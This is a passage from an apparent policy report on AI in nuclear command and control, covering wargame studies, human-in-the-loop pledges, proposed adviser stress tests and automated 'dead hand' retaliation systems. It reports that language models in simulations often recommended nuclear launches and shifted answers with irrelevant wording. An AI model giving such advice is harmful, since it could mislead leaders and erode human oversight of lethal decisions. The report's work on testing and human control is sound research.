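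Most of Payne's evidence is about models that play leaders, a role no government proposes to give them. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that militaries already use models in decision support. A person can question or ignore an adviser's recommendation, whereas a leader's move takes effect at once. Real advice would also come with conditions, as the "None of the above" answers suggest. Still, most of Touchent's models, which acted as advisers, recommended launching. How much harm such advice would do depends on who receives it and on their automation bias. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect the danger to come from AI that amplifies human blind spots and floods leaders with information.

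The experiments therefore can't predict how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president. They provide much stronger evidence that its recommendation could depend on details that shouldn't matter. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, proposes that no wargame using language models should inform a crisis response without a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for that use. Matlin would use such games for stress tests, which can reveal failures but can't prove a system is safe.

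### A test with a ten-minute clock

A useful stress test of an adviser would reproduce the adviser's job. The model would receive the information a commander's staff would have at step 6 and write a short briefing on the sensor readings, what remains unknown, which options exist, and how long each stays open. Waiting for more data would always be an option. The test would not award points for territory, and the model could write freely instead of choosing from a fixed list.

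The clock would run in real time and include the time people need to read. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words over 329 turns, or nearly 1,200 words per side per turn. A leader reading 240 words a minute would need five minutes for that, half the time available. The briefing should probably be at most 150 words, with the supporting records easy to open from it.

The test would be timed, and new information would arrive as it ran. It might begin with a satellite report of several launches and add radar data after five minutes. In some cases the radar would confirm the attack, and in others it would show nothing or be out of order. Because the testers would write the cases, they would know whether each attack was real. They could check whether the model's stated probability of an attack moved in the right direction, and whether the model invented a source or left out a reason for doubt.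 They would have no similar answer key for what a president should do, so a panel of former officers and officials could agree beforehand on which advice would be unacceptable, such as recommending a launch based on one unconfirmed sensor.

The testers would then make many small variations of each case. They would swap the countries' names, reword the question, change the language, reverse the order of the options, and give the model a goal in only some versions. They would also run each case with and without the deadline, which Payne's design did not allow. As with false-alarm rates, showing that unacceptable advice appears in fewer than 1 per cent of runs of one version would take about 300 runs without a single instance. Testing ten versions of each of 20 cases would therefore take 60,000 runs, less than a sixth of the number of responses in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark.

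The human part would be smaller and more expensive. Former officials and officers would play the president in four groups: one with no AI, one with the model's briefing, one with a briefing containing a planted error, and one with the same faulty briefing under a staff officer's name. Comparing the last two would show whether people trust a machine more than a colleague, which the Petrov-style experiment could not show. With about 60 people in each group, the testers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in mistaken launches from 10 to 30 per cent. They would also record whether the players waited for the radar data, what they asked, and how much of the ten minutes they spent reading.

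All of this would require the complete system that officers would use, with the same model version, instructions, documents and tools. Replacing the model would mean starting again, because even the strong preference that Fitoussi found in Sonnet 5.5 did not appear in Opus 5.5.

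## What "a human in the loop" requires for nuclear weapons

Even a model that passed such a test would only be an adviser, because the United States has promised to keep a "human in the loop" for nuclear decisions. How much that promise rules out depends on which steps it covers and what the person in the loop can do.

### What the terms mean

As with Patriot's two modes, a system with a human in the loop waits for approval, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. If the person is asleep, confused or cut off, only the system with a human on the loop acts. A supervisor who notices a mistake late can still correct it at the warning stage, but not after a launch.

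The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons that states have held at the United Nations since 2014, but states have never agreed on a definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report that lists what states think an operator needs. The operator should have enough information about the weapon and the situation, and be able to exercise judgement, change the mission, switch the system off, and limit the targets, area and duration. Russia considers the word "meaningful" inappropriate. Britain wants human involvement to vary with the context, and the United States prefers the term "human judgment", as in Directive 3000.09.

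States drew up that list for conventional weapons, but it suggests a simple test for nuclear ones. A person who approves an action is deciding only if they have time to think, some information that doesn't come from the system they are checking, and a realistic alternative. If any of these is missing, the approval is a formality, even with a human in the loop. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003, for example, had no independent information.

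### What governments have promised

The October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main public statement of nuclear policy, contains the broadest US commitment. It promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The commitment does not cover interception. "Informing" covers the warning assessment and the advice (steps 5 and 6), and perhaps detection and tracking (steps 1 and 2). "Executing" covers the order and the launch (steps 8 and 9), which follow the president's own decision (step 7).

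The United States, Britain and France had used similar words in July 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control and involvement in actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Their promise covers the same steps, but "involvement" is looser than "in the loop" because a person can be involved in an action without having to approve it.

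Neither text defines "critical". In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, recalls that when he proposed a pledge in mid-2021, Pentagon officials found it weird and asked why anyone would let AI decide to use nuclear weapons. He thinks the sentence got into the review partly because they had bigger concerns. McGuire rejects the common summary of the pledge as "no AI in NC3". He expects AI to greatly benefit early warning, but wants to keep it out of the decision to use the weapons.

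In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers only step 7. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that it took a couple of years to get the Chinese to make the statement. He wouldn't call it an agreement, but he considers it a success that both governments published the same sentence.

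A month later Congress added its own version to the annual defence act, the NDAA. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions ..." on nuclear use. It also said that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards through the way weapons function or forces validate orders. These provisions cover steps 8 and 9. Congress assumed that the president makes the decision at step 7, and it didn't restrict AI in warning or advice. In the same section, it spoke favourably of AI in early-warning networks.

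Section 1638 barely overlaps with the Lima statement agreed by Biden and Xi, because the statement is about making the decision and the section is about carrying it out. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) nevertheless described them as the same policy. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it keeps final authorisation under human control. That was probably the intention, but the section is a statement of policy with no penalty and no duty to report, and Congress can tighten or drop it in any later defence act. A 2023 bill that did not become law would have gone further by banning federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

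The Pentagon restated its position in February 2026, during its dispute with Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a senior defence official said that the policy remained a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". Read literally, this covers only step 7, but the official presented it as existing policy, so the Pentagon may not have meant to narrow its 2022 promise. Dropping the word "informing" from that promise would still matter. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it to interpret vast streams of data.

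### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". SI, short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.

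Taken literally, the first half of that quotation covers every step, including interception, but requires only that a human be involved in a decision that the AI makes. The second half forbids autonomy only for "major" actions, which certainly include a nuclear strike but may not include firing one interceptor at one missile.

The written record is more limited. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It attributes the remark to Xi alone and doesn't mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. On the same day, Trump, Xi and President Putin issued a joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must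 never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the declaration doesn't mention AI. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The sentence from Lima is therefore still the clearest statement on AI and nuclear weapons that Washington and Beijing have both put in writing. They could take the subject further through the regular dialogue on AI and the communication channel for AI incidents that both governments announced in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from each government.

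### Russia and the other nuclear states

Russia has no clear official position. The commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because nobody had fully studied the technology. That judgement could change as AI improves. Outside researchers nevertheless find broad support among Russian experts for keeping people in charge.

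Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France endorsed a document from a 2024 summit on military AI that calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. India has made no such statement, although retired Indian officers have argued for one. Under India's published nuclear command structure, only a political council can authorise use, and an executive council supplies the information. A promise that covered only authorisation would leave India free to use AI throughout the executive council's work. Israel does not discuss its nuclear weapons.

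North Korea hasn't commented on AI either, but its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't specify whether "automatic" means that a machine would launch the strike or that officers would do so under standing orders.

### Four cases

These commitments can be tested on four arrangements that a military might actually build. The table shows whether each arrangement would satisfy the words.

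| Arrangement | US review, 2022 | Biden–Xi, 2024 | Section 1638 | Pentagon, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model filters the warning data | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model ranks the options and shows the president three | Only if staff approve the list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model drafts an order and a person approves it in seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A leader authorises an automatic response in advance | No | Arguably | No | Arguably |

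**Filtering.** If sensors send 10,000 readings a day and a model passes 20 to the crew, the crew can study those 20 and reject a false alarm. But it can't notice a reading the model left out, which might be the one that shows a sensor is faulty. It is unclear whether the 2022 wording requires a person to approve each filtering step. Filtering seems critical to informing the president, yet detection programs have filtered sensor data for decades without such approval. A language model differs from a program with a fixed threshold, which a crew can learn, because the model may drop two similar readings for different reasons.

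The crew can still exercise human judgement under this arrangement if they can open the full data and someone regularly checks what the model discards. If the model makes a particular mistake ten times a day, checking 100 randomly chosen discarded readings a day would catch it about once every ten days. That is fast enough to find a recurring fault in peacetime, but too slow to catch a new one during an attack.

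If a model ranks 12 options that planners have on file and shows the president three, it is choosing among 220 possible sets. The president still makes the final decision, but the model has already made most of the choice, and if all three options are strikes, waiting may never come up. Human staff can narrow the choice in the same way, as General Butler's complaint about the pressure on presidents showed. But a president can ask a general why an option is missing, and the general will know. Someone on the staff should therefore be able to explain what the model left out and change the list before the president sees it. The list should always include waiting. Under those conditions, a president could be better informed than with today's book of strike options.

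**Approving in seconds.** All four texts allow a person to approve something in seconds, which is sometimes harmless. If the president has already chosen a plan and software turns it into a coded message, an officer can check in a few seconds that the message matches the written plan. But if the model drafts an order to attack and the president first hears of the idea when asked to approve it, a few seconds is only enough time to decide whether to trust the model. Pressing a key is a "positive human action" in both cases, so section 1638 allows both.

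**Authorising in advance.** A leader who sets the conditions for an automatic response can consider them for weeks, far longer than any president would have during an attack. Setting them is a real decision, and a lawyer could argue that it satisfies the Lima statement and the Pentagon's wording of 2026. But the leader has judged only a description of an attack, and nobody judges whether the actual event fits it. An automatic system connected to NORAD's displays in November 1979 would have registered a massive Soviet attack, because the displays were showing data from an exercise. The 2022 wording excludes this arrangement because it requires a human in the loop while the order is carried out. The result would differ if the leader authorised officers in advance instead of a machine, since officers can still look at the circumstances and hold back. Russia's Perimeter system, built to retaliate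 if an attack kills the leadership, raises the same issue.

Humans might also be left out of decisions after the first nuclear strike. Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and hit the targets. The United States has no such nuclear weapons, and he was looking about 30 years ahead. McGuire insists that a human must make the first decision, but expects that later ones would be delegated, perhaps to AI. The review doesn't allow for that, because it promises a human in the loop "in all cases", including decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. A nuclear war might still end after one weapon if a person can decide not to fire another.

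### Making human control work in practice

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need to turn the political principle of keeping a human in the loop into operational safeguards. Most candidate safeguards extend what nuclear commands already do.

The warning commander needs at least one report that has not passed through the same AI system as the others. As the false-alarm example showed, two reports that share an error provide little more evidence than one. A rule could require an officer to confirm the main claim of any AI-written summary directly with a sensor station, as crews did with warnings in 1979 and 1980, before the summary reaches the president.

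A president also needs a minimum set of information, fixed in advance so that nobody has to negotiate it during an attack. A reasonable minimum would cover which sensors have reported, whether they agree, what the crews doubt, how long each option remains available, and which statements came from a model. The briefing officer should have to tell the president if any of this is missing.

The ability to reject advice is harder to guarantee. An officer who can refuse only by stopping the whole process is unlikely to do so over a vague doubt, so the procedure should include smaller steps, such as asking for a second assessment or continuing without the model. Su and colleagues also suggest an emergency shutdown for AI in nuclear systems, modelled on a promise that technology companies made in Seoul in 2024. Continuing without the model or shutting it down is only useful if crews can still do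 the job, so they would have to practise working without it.

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) gives a larger reason to protect refusal. In today's forces, an unlawful or forged order passes through many people who might question it. Software that carries out every order removes that protection, so a single hacked or reckless commander could control everything below. Torges draws three remedies from nuclear command. Codes can ensure that forces obey only genuine orders. Separate systems can limit how much any one commander or computer controls. Commitments of force can require more than one party, or allow refusal on narrow grounds such as legality. Torges expects leaders to welcome the first two, which protect their control, and to resist the third, which limits it. US sole authority fits that prediction, because the weapons have elaborate codes but no second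 person has to agree with the president.

To make it possible to check whether human review works, the system should record what the model received, what it wrote, what people changed, and how long they took. After each false alarm, investigators could use these records to see whether anyone checked the model's output before accepting it.

Exercises can measure the same thing directly. Trainers could give a crew 100 recommendations from a model, 20 of them deliberately wrong. A crew that approves all 100 catches none of the errors, even though there is a human in the loop. A crew that rejects 50 at random catches about ten of the errors but also rejects about 40 good recommendations. A crew that rejects 18 of the 20 wrong ones and only four of the 80 right ones is exercising judgement. To show that crews miss fewer than one in 20 errors, trainers would need them to catch every one of about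 60 planted errors, by the same calculation as for false-alarm rates. A command could collect that many over a few months of routine training.

Fail-safe reviews would look at the whole system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States conducted one in 2022. The organisation wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct new ones that take AI into account, because older reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Developers replace their models every few months, so a review held every few years would often assess a model that is no longer in use. Replacing a model should therefore reopen the relevant part of the review.

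Governments could do some of this together. Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an early goal, since experts believe no country operates one yet. To prevent evasion, the ban might have to cover every uncrewed vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, which would make it much harder to negotiate. They also suggest adapting crisis hotlines. The new US–Chinese channel for AI incidents could serve as one if officials agree beforehand that a faulty warning model counts as an incident.

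### Secrecy, verification and delay

Governments have good reason to keep the details of nuclear command secret, because an adversary who knew exactly how crews check a warning could try to defeat the checks. Vaddi also describes each military's adoption of AI as a well-kept secret. But a government can publish a rule without revealing the design of the system it governs. The United States says publicly that its nuclear weapons need codes and that launches need more than one person, while keeping the codes secret. It could also say whether a generative model writes or filters what the warning commander sees. Reviewers with security clearances could check the details that stay secret.

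Verification between countries is a more serious problem. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether an officer read a briefing before approving it, and a software update could remove a safeguard in minutes. No inspection regime now in prospect would solve this. Some safeguards don't depend on verification, because no leader benefits from a missile force that acts on a forged order or a hallucinated attack. For other safeguards, states can start with behaviour that both sides can observe, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. There is little dialogue to build on now. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China and the United States last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Washington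 ended its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine.

Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control over nuclear use because they worry that endorsing it would imply that it is acceptable for a human to order a nuclear strike. The United States left the principle out of a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought those countries' support. A country could endorse the principle without that implication by stating in the same text that it opposes any use of nuclear weapons, whether a human or a machine decides on it.

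The remaining objection is that every check takes time. A president would need about 40 seconds to read a 150-word briefing, perhaps a minute to ask about two sensors, and 20 seconds to hear the chosen option read back. Those two minutes seem acceptable in Blair's timeline for a Russian ICBM attack, which allows seven, but an attack from a nearby submarine would leave only about two and a half. Other countries may have even less time. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

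Much of the checking can happen beforehand, in exercises and reviews, and officers can question the sensor stations while others contact the president. But no procedure lets a person make a considered decision in 30 seconds. If a government plans to launch within that time, a human's approval of the order can satisfy most of the promises above, but whoever wrote the plan or built the warning system will have made the judgement.

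## Whether short decision time justifies handing decisions to machines

If nobody can make a considered decision in 30 seconds, perhaps a machine should make it. This argument from speed has four premises:

1. An attack may leave too little time for people to decide.
2. Failing to respond in time would be disastrous.
3. A machine can respond in time.
4. The machine's errors would cost less than human delay.

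All four are sometimes true of interception. A ship's crew may have six seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a boost-phase shot may have to happen within Emil Michael's 90 seconds. A warhead that nobody stops will probably explode. Automatic defences have fired in time for decades, and a mistaken shot usually wastes only an interceptor, though mistaken Patriot shots killed people in 2003. In mid-course flight, a crew may have 15 minutes, which is enough time for people to decide. Still, the argument justifies some automatic interception.

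### Why a counterstrike is different

The seven-minute deadline applies only to the missiles in silos. Submarines can retaliate later, as long as someone authorized to give the order survives and can communicate with them.

A counterstrike doesn't stop warheads already in flight, so a president who waits loses mainly the silo missiles. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 400 US silos, each warhead has an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying its silo, and each silo missile carries one warhead. On average, 16 missiles survive. Suppose another 500 warheads are safe on submarines at sea, roughly half of what outside analysts think US submarines carry. A president who waits then has 516 warheads, compared with 900 for one who launches on warning. Russia has about 170 cities of more than 100,000 people, so 516 warheads would still be a devastating reply.

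A computer could send a launch order within seconds, but it can't make the evidence arrive sooner. A machine that launched at minute four, before the ground radars could detect the missiles, would rely on satellites alone, the kind of sensor that failed in 1983. If it waited for the radars, it would save only the time leaders spend talking, and somebody might notice a mistake during that time.

The comparison of errors can be written as a rule. Responding at once makes sense only if

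odds that the attack is real > cost of a mistaken response ÷ cost of waiting

The same machine, with the same accuracy, can be good enough to fire an interceptor but not nearly good enough to start a counterstrike, because the consequences of error differ. Suppose that losing a city is 10,000 times as bad as wasting an interceptor. Firing is then worthwhile whenever the odds of a real attack are better than 1 to 10,000, and the single-sensor alert in the earlier example gave odds of about 1 to 100. Now suppose that starting a nuclear war by mistake is 1,000 times as bad as losing the silo missiles. A launch would need odds of 1,000 to 1, and even two independent sensors gave only 98 to 1. These ratios are invented, and a supporter of prompt launch could dispute them, but the second ratio would have to fall below 98 before the two-sensor alert justified a launch.

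| | Interception | Counterstrike with silo missiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of acting on a false alarm | Usually one interceptor; at worst an aircraft or a crewed rocket, or a crisis with its owner | Probably a nuclear war |
| Reversibility | Crews can order some interceptors to self-destruct | None after launch |
| What waiting loses | A chance to stop the warhead, perhaps the last | Most of the silo missiles |
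| Chance to act later | Only if another layer of defence can still reach the warhead | Submarines can retaliate if an order reaches them |

The main weakness in the case for waiting is in the bottom right cell of the table. An attack that killed the president and cut communications might leave hundreds of warheads at sea with nobody able to order their use.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

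Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two US specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI. Deterrence, they reasoned, requires an adversary to believe that the United States will detect an attack, decide on a response and get the order to its forces. When missiles replaced bombers, the warning time shrank from hours to minutes, but American leaders remained confident that they could act in time. Newer weapons may end that confidence, because a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles could slip past the radars and disable parts of the command system before the main attack.

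They considered four ways to deal with the shrinking time for a decision. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, for instance by putting ICBMs on roads and railways, but this would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, which they called "antithetical to American values". It could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that they would face the same short warning and want arms control, but if one country refused to negotiate, this could lead to an arms race. The fourth option was a system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand, and direct the forces. They acknowledged that AI has failed in many ways, and wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time, whichever remedy the country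 chose.

A reply in War on the Rocks called an autonomous system "a recipe for disaster" and described the assessment of the threat as unrealistic. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), Lowther and McGiffin explained the design in more detail. Soon after an election, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warning data faster than today's system and show the president the previously chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a scenario and authorise the response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary so. Wherever the system used AI, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree, and a person would step in if they didn't. Lowther and McGiffin argue that this would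 not give AI the authority to decide, because the president would have chosen the responses in advance.

Their best argument is that presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would first face the decision in a real attack. But manual mode, or a day of rehearsal each year, would solve that problem without letting software authorise anything.

The new weapons are also a weaker reason for automatic launch than they first appear. At five times the speed of sound, a cruise missile covers about 540 km in six minutes. The US silos, in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming and neighbouring states, are farther than that from the sea, but Washington is closer. A missile that arrives in six minutes therefore mainly threatens the president, which is a stronger reason to protect the line of succession than to launch ICBMs faster. Faster decisions also won't help if a stealthy missile goes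 undetected until it lands.

Requiring the algorithms to agree would prevent some errors, but it would not have prevented the one in 1979, because they would all have received the same exercise data. The rule also works worst when the system is most needed. If each of three algorithms has an 80 per cent chance of recognising an unfamiliar kind of attack, and their errors are independent, all three will recognise it only 51 per cent of the time. In most of the other cases they would disagree, and a human would have to decide during an attack that was supposedly too fast for a human to handle.

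### What is known about Perimeter

Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system nicknamed "Dead hand", did not need a language model. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reconstructed a test of the system on 13 November 1984 from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and US officials confirmed key details.

The general staff began by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. From then on the station could act without further orders. In a real war, its equipment would have detected a loss of contact with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby, then put together a launch order. The station would have sent the order through a buried antenna to rockets up to 600 miles away that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. For half an hour, these rockets would have flown over the missile fields broadcasting the command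 to fire. In the test, one such rocket relayed the order to an ICBM in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

Accounts differ on whether anyone in the bunker had a real choice. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in a 1992 interview that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the system and that nobody needed to push a button (published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarises a 2009 *Wired* article that described authority passing to a single man with a launch button. These accounts could all describe the same few officers but differ on how free they were to refuse. Whether Perimeter had a human in the loop depends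 on that freedom, and public evidence doesn't settle how much they had.

Korobushin and Blair agree that Perimeter stayed off until the leadership activated it, and Korobushin said this would happen only in a crisis. Both also say it waited for signs of nuclear explosions, unlike the American proposal, whose automatic mode would respond to weapons still in flight. None of the four false alarms described earlier involved an explosion, so none would have met Perimeter's conditions. The system may even have made Soviet leaders more patient, since they could wait for proof of an attack, knowing that retaliation would follow if they died. But a single accidental or terrorist explosion, together with a communications failure, could have looked like the start of a war. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis.

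Russia still maintains at least part of the system. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a missile regiment at Yurya operates Sirena-M rockets, which recently replaced an older version. Analysts believe these rockets carry no nuclear weapons and are a backup means of sending launch codes. This is good evidence that the transmitting rockets remain in service, but it doesn't show whether sensors can still trigger their launch. The paper also reports that an order from President Putin is believed to normally need a second signature, from the defence minister or the chief of the general staff, a check that an automatic launch would bypass.

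The United States relied on people for the same purpose. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, US commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Under such an arrangement, called pre-delegation, an officer might launch recklessly or by mistake, but can also decide not to launch.

### When an automated threat works

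Even a system that nobody should ever use might be useful as a threat. Between nuclear powers, a threat to use nuclear weapons is often hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but that would not stop a computer. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether this makes an automated threat more effective.

The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed the orders, and in the automated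 version, the system is switched on.

| | 800 members of the UK public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the UK public, 2024 | 117 UK members of parliament, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who saw what | Each person saw one version | Each person saw one version, with milder wording | Each MP saw both versions |
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher when automated | Significantly higher when automated | About 39% in both |
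| Support for NATO action | Lower when automated | No significant difference | About 9 points lower when automated |

In the 2023 study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed NATO action, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary one. The first group also put the chance of an accidental Russian launch 13 points higher. Fear of an accident may have made the threat more effective. The milder 2024 wording left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

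The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they became less willing to act even though they did not think a nuclear launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate because the system was unfamiliar, or may have expected that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Seeing both versions may also have encouraged them to give different answers. In a real crisis, nobody could easily confirm that the system was on, and a leader could be bluffing about it.

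Effectiveness is also a poor guide to whether a country should want such a system. Suppose, roughly in line with the MPs' answers, that NATO would act in 50 per cent of such crises under an ordinary threat and 41 per cent under an automated one. If Putin would carry out the ordinary threat one time in ten, the risk of nuclear use is 5 per cent. If the automated system always launches when NATO acts, the risk is 41 per cent. The automated threat deters NATO more often but is about eight times as likely to end in a nuclear attack. It would reduce the risk only if Putin were more than 82 per cent likely to carry out the ordinary threat.

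An off switch would give the leader a way out, but an adversary who knew about it would find the threat less convincing. Once the threat has failed, carrying it out gains nothing. Schwartz and Horowitz write that their findings don't mean states should adopt these systems. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they contrast Perimeter, whose purpose was defensive, with a system that protects an invasion. They think the temptation to build the second kind is real and that other governments should prepare for it.

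### Models that explore escalation but don't decide

Many people who reject automatic launch still want AI to help with nuclear planning. General Cotton told the Senate in 2025 that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the conservative Heritage Foundation argues that the Pentagon should use language models to explore how an adversary might react, while humans choose the actions and targets.

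Peters gives the example of a conventional American attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. A model might predict a 68 per cent chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks on US bases, 20 per cent that it would do nothing, 10 per cent that it would destroy the base on Guam with a nuclear weapon, and 2 per cent that it would strike Hawaii with one. Commanders would treat this prediction as one input to their decision. Peters concludes that if models can predict an adversary's behaviour better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

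That conclusion is reasonable, but nobody can tell whether its condition is true in nuclear crises. To distinguish a 2 per cent risk of a strike on Hawaii from a 4 per cent risk, researchers would need to observe about 500 comparable crises, and there have been none. They could test a model's forecasts of smaller events, such as responses to military exercises or sanctions, but a model that forecasts those well might still forecast nuclear war badly. In the simulations described earlier, a model's choices could change with the wording or language of the question, which is another reason for doubt.

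The model would be more useful for suggesting possibilities than for estimating their probabilities. It could list twenty ways China might respond to the attack, including some the planners had missed, and specialists could then examine each one. This would suit peacetime planning, when checking a bad suggestion would waste only an afternoon. Peters also imagines a commander asking a model which nuclear strike would be most likely to end a war that had already gone nuclear. The staff would then have much less time to challenge the answer, and a figure like 68 per cent could seem far more certain than it was.

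Paul Scharre and Michael Depp also see both benefits and risks in nuclear AI. In June 2026 they revisited their 2024 argument, judging that nuclear uses were not a Pentagon priority and reporting "modest progress" towards agreement among nuclear-armed states on human control. They had called for such commitments in 2024, and they regard China's public acceptance of the principle of human control in November 2024 as a valuable first step, with much work still to do. If nuclear uses are indeed not a priority, the Pentagon has time to set rules for these tools before anyone depends on them.

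### Gaining time instead

The other response to a short deadline is to speed up the launch process after the president's decision, when no judgment is left to make. Korobushin said that Soviet orders took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites and that missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. Radar would have confirmed an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, so Soviet leaders could have taken more than ten minutes to decide and still launched in time. Blair allows ten minutes for launching the American ICBMs. Halving that would give the president twelve minutes to decide instead of seven, a larger gain than AI is likely to offer by speeding up the first assessment. But a faster launch would also leave less time to stop a mistaken order.

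Better communications could also save time before the decision, since Blair allows five minutes just to get the president and advisers on the line. Protecting the command system would help even more, because it would let leaders wait until after an attack to decide. Russia has spent heavily on such protection, and TWZ's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* (2020) reported that a new hardened command post was nearly complete.

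Dropping launch on warning would be a more radical change. The president would then have no reason to decide before the first warhead landed. In 1993 Blair wanted to go further by taking all nuclear forces off alert, storing warheads separately from their missiles, and withdrawing any authority for commanders to launch without civilian permission.

Supporters of prompt launch have serious objections. If an adversary knew that the silo missiles would stay in the ground, it could plan to destroy them. At present it must consider that its warheads might hit empty silos. Without the silo missiles, retaliation would also depend heavily on the submarines, and a breakthrough in tracking submarines could put the whole deterrent at risk. Mobile ICBMs would reduce that dependence, but Lowther and McGiffin point out that deploying them would require radically changing a modernisation plan that was already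 expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

Another objection is that a prompt counterstrike might save lives by destroying missiles that the enemy had not yet fired. However, an attacker expecting retaliation would have good reason to fire its silo missiles first or move its mobile ones. Some options do expire, as TWZ notes, and the risk of losing them by waiting has to be weighed against the chance that there is no attack.

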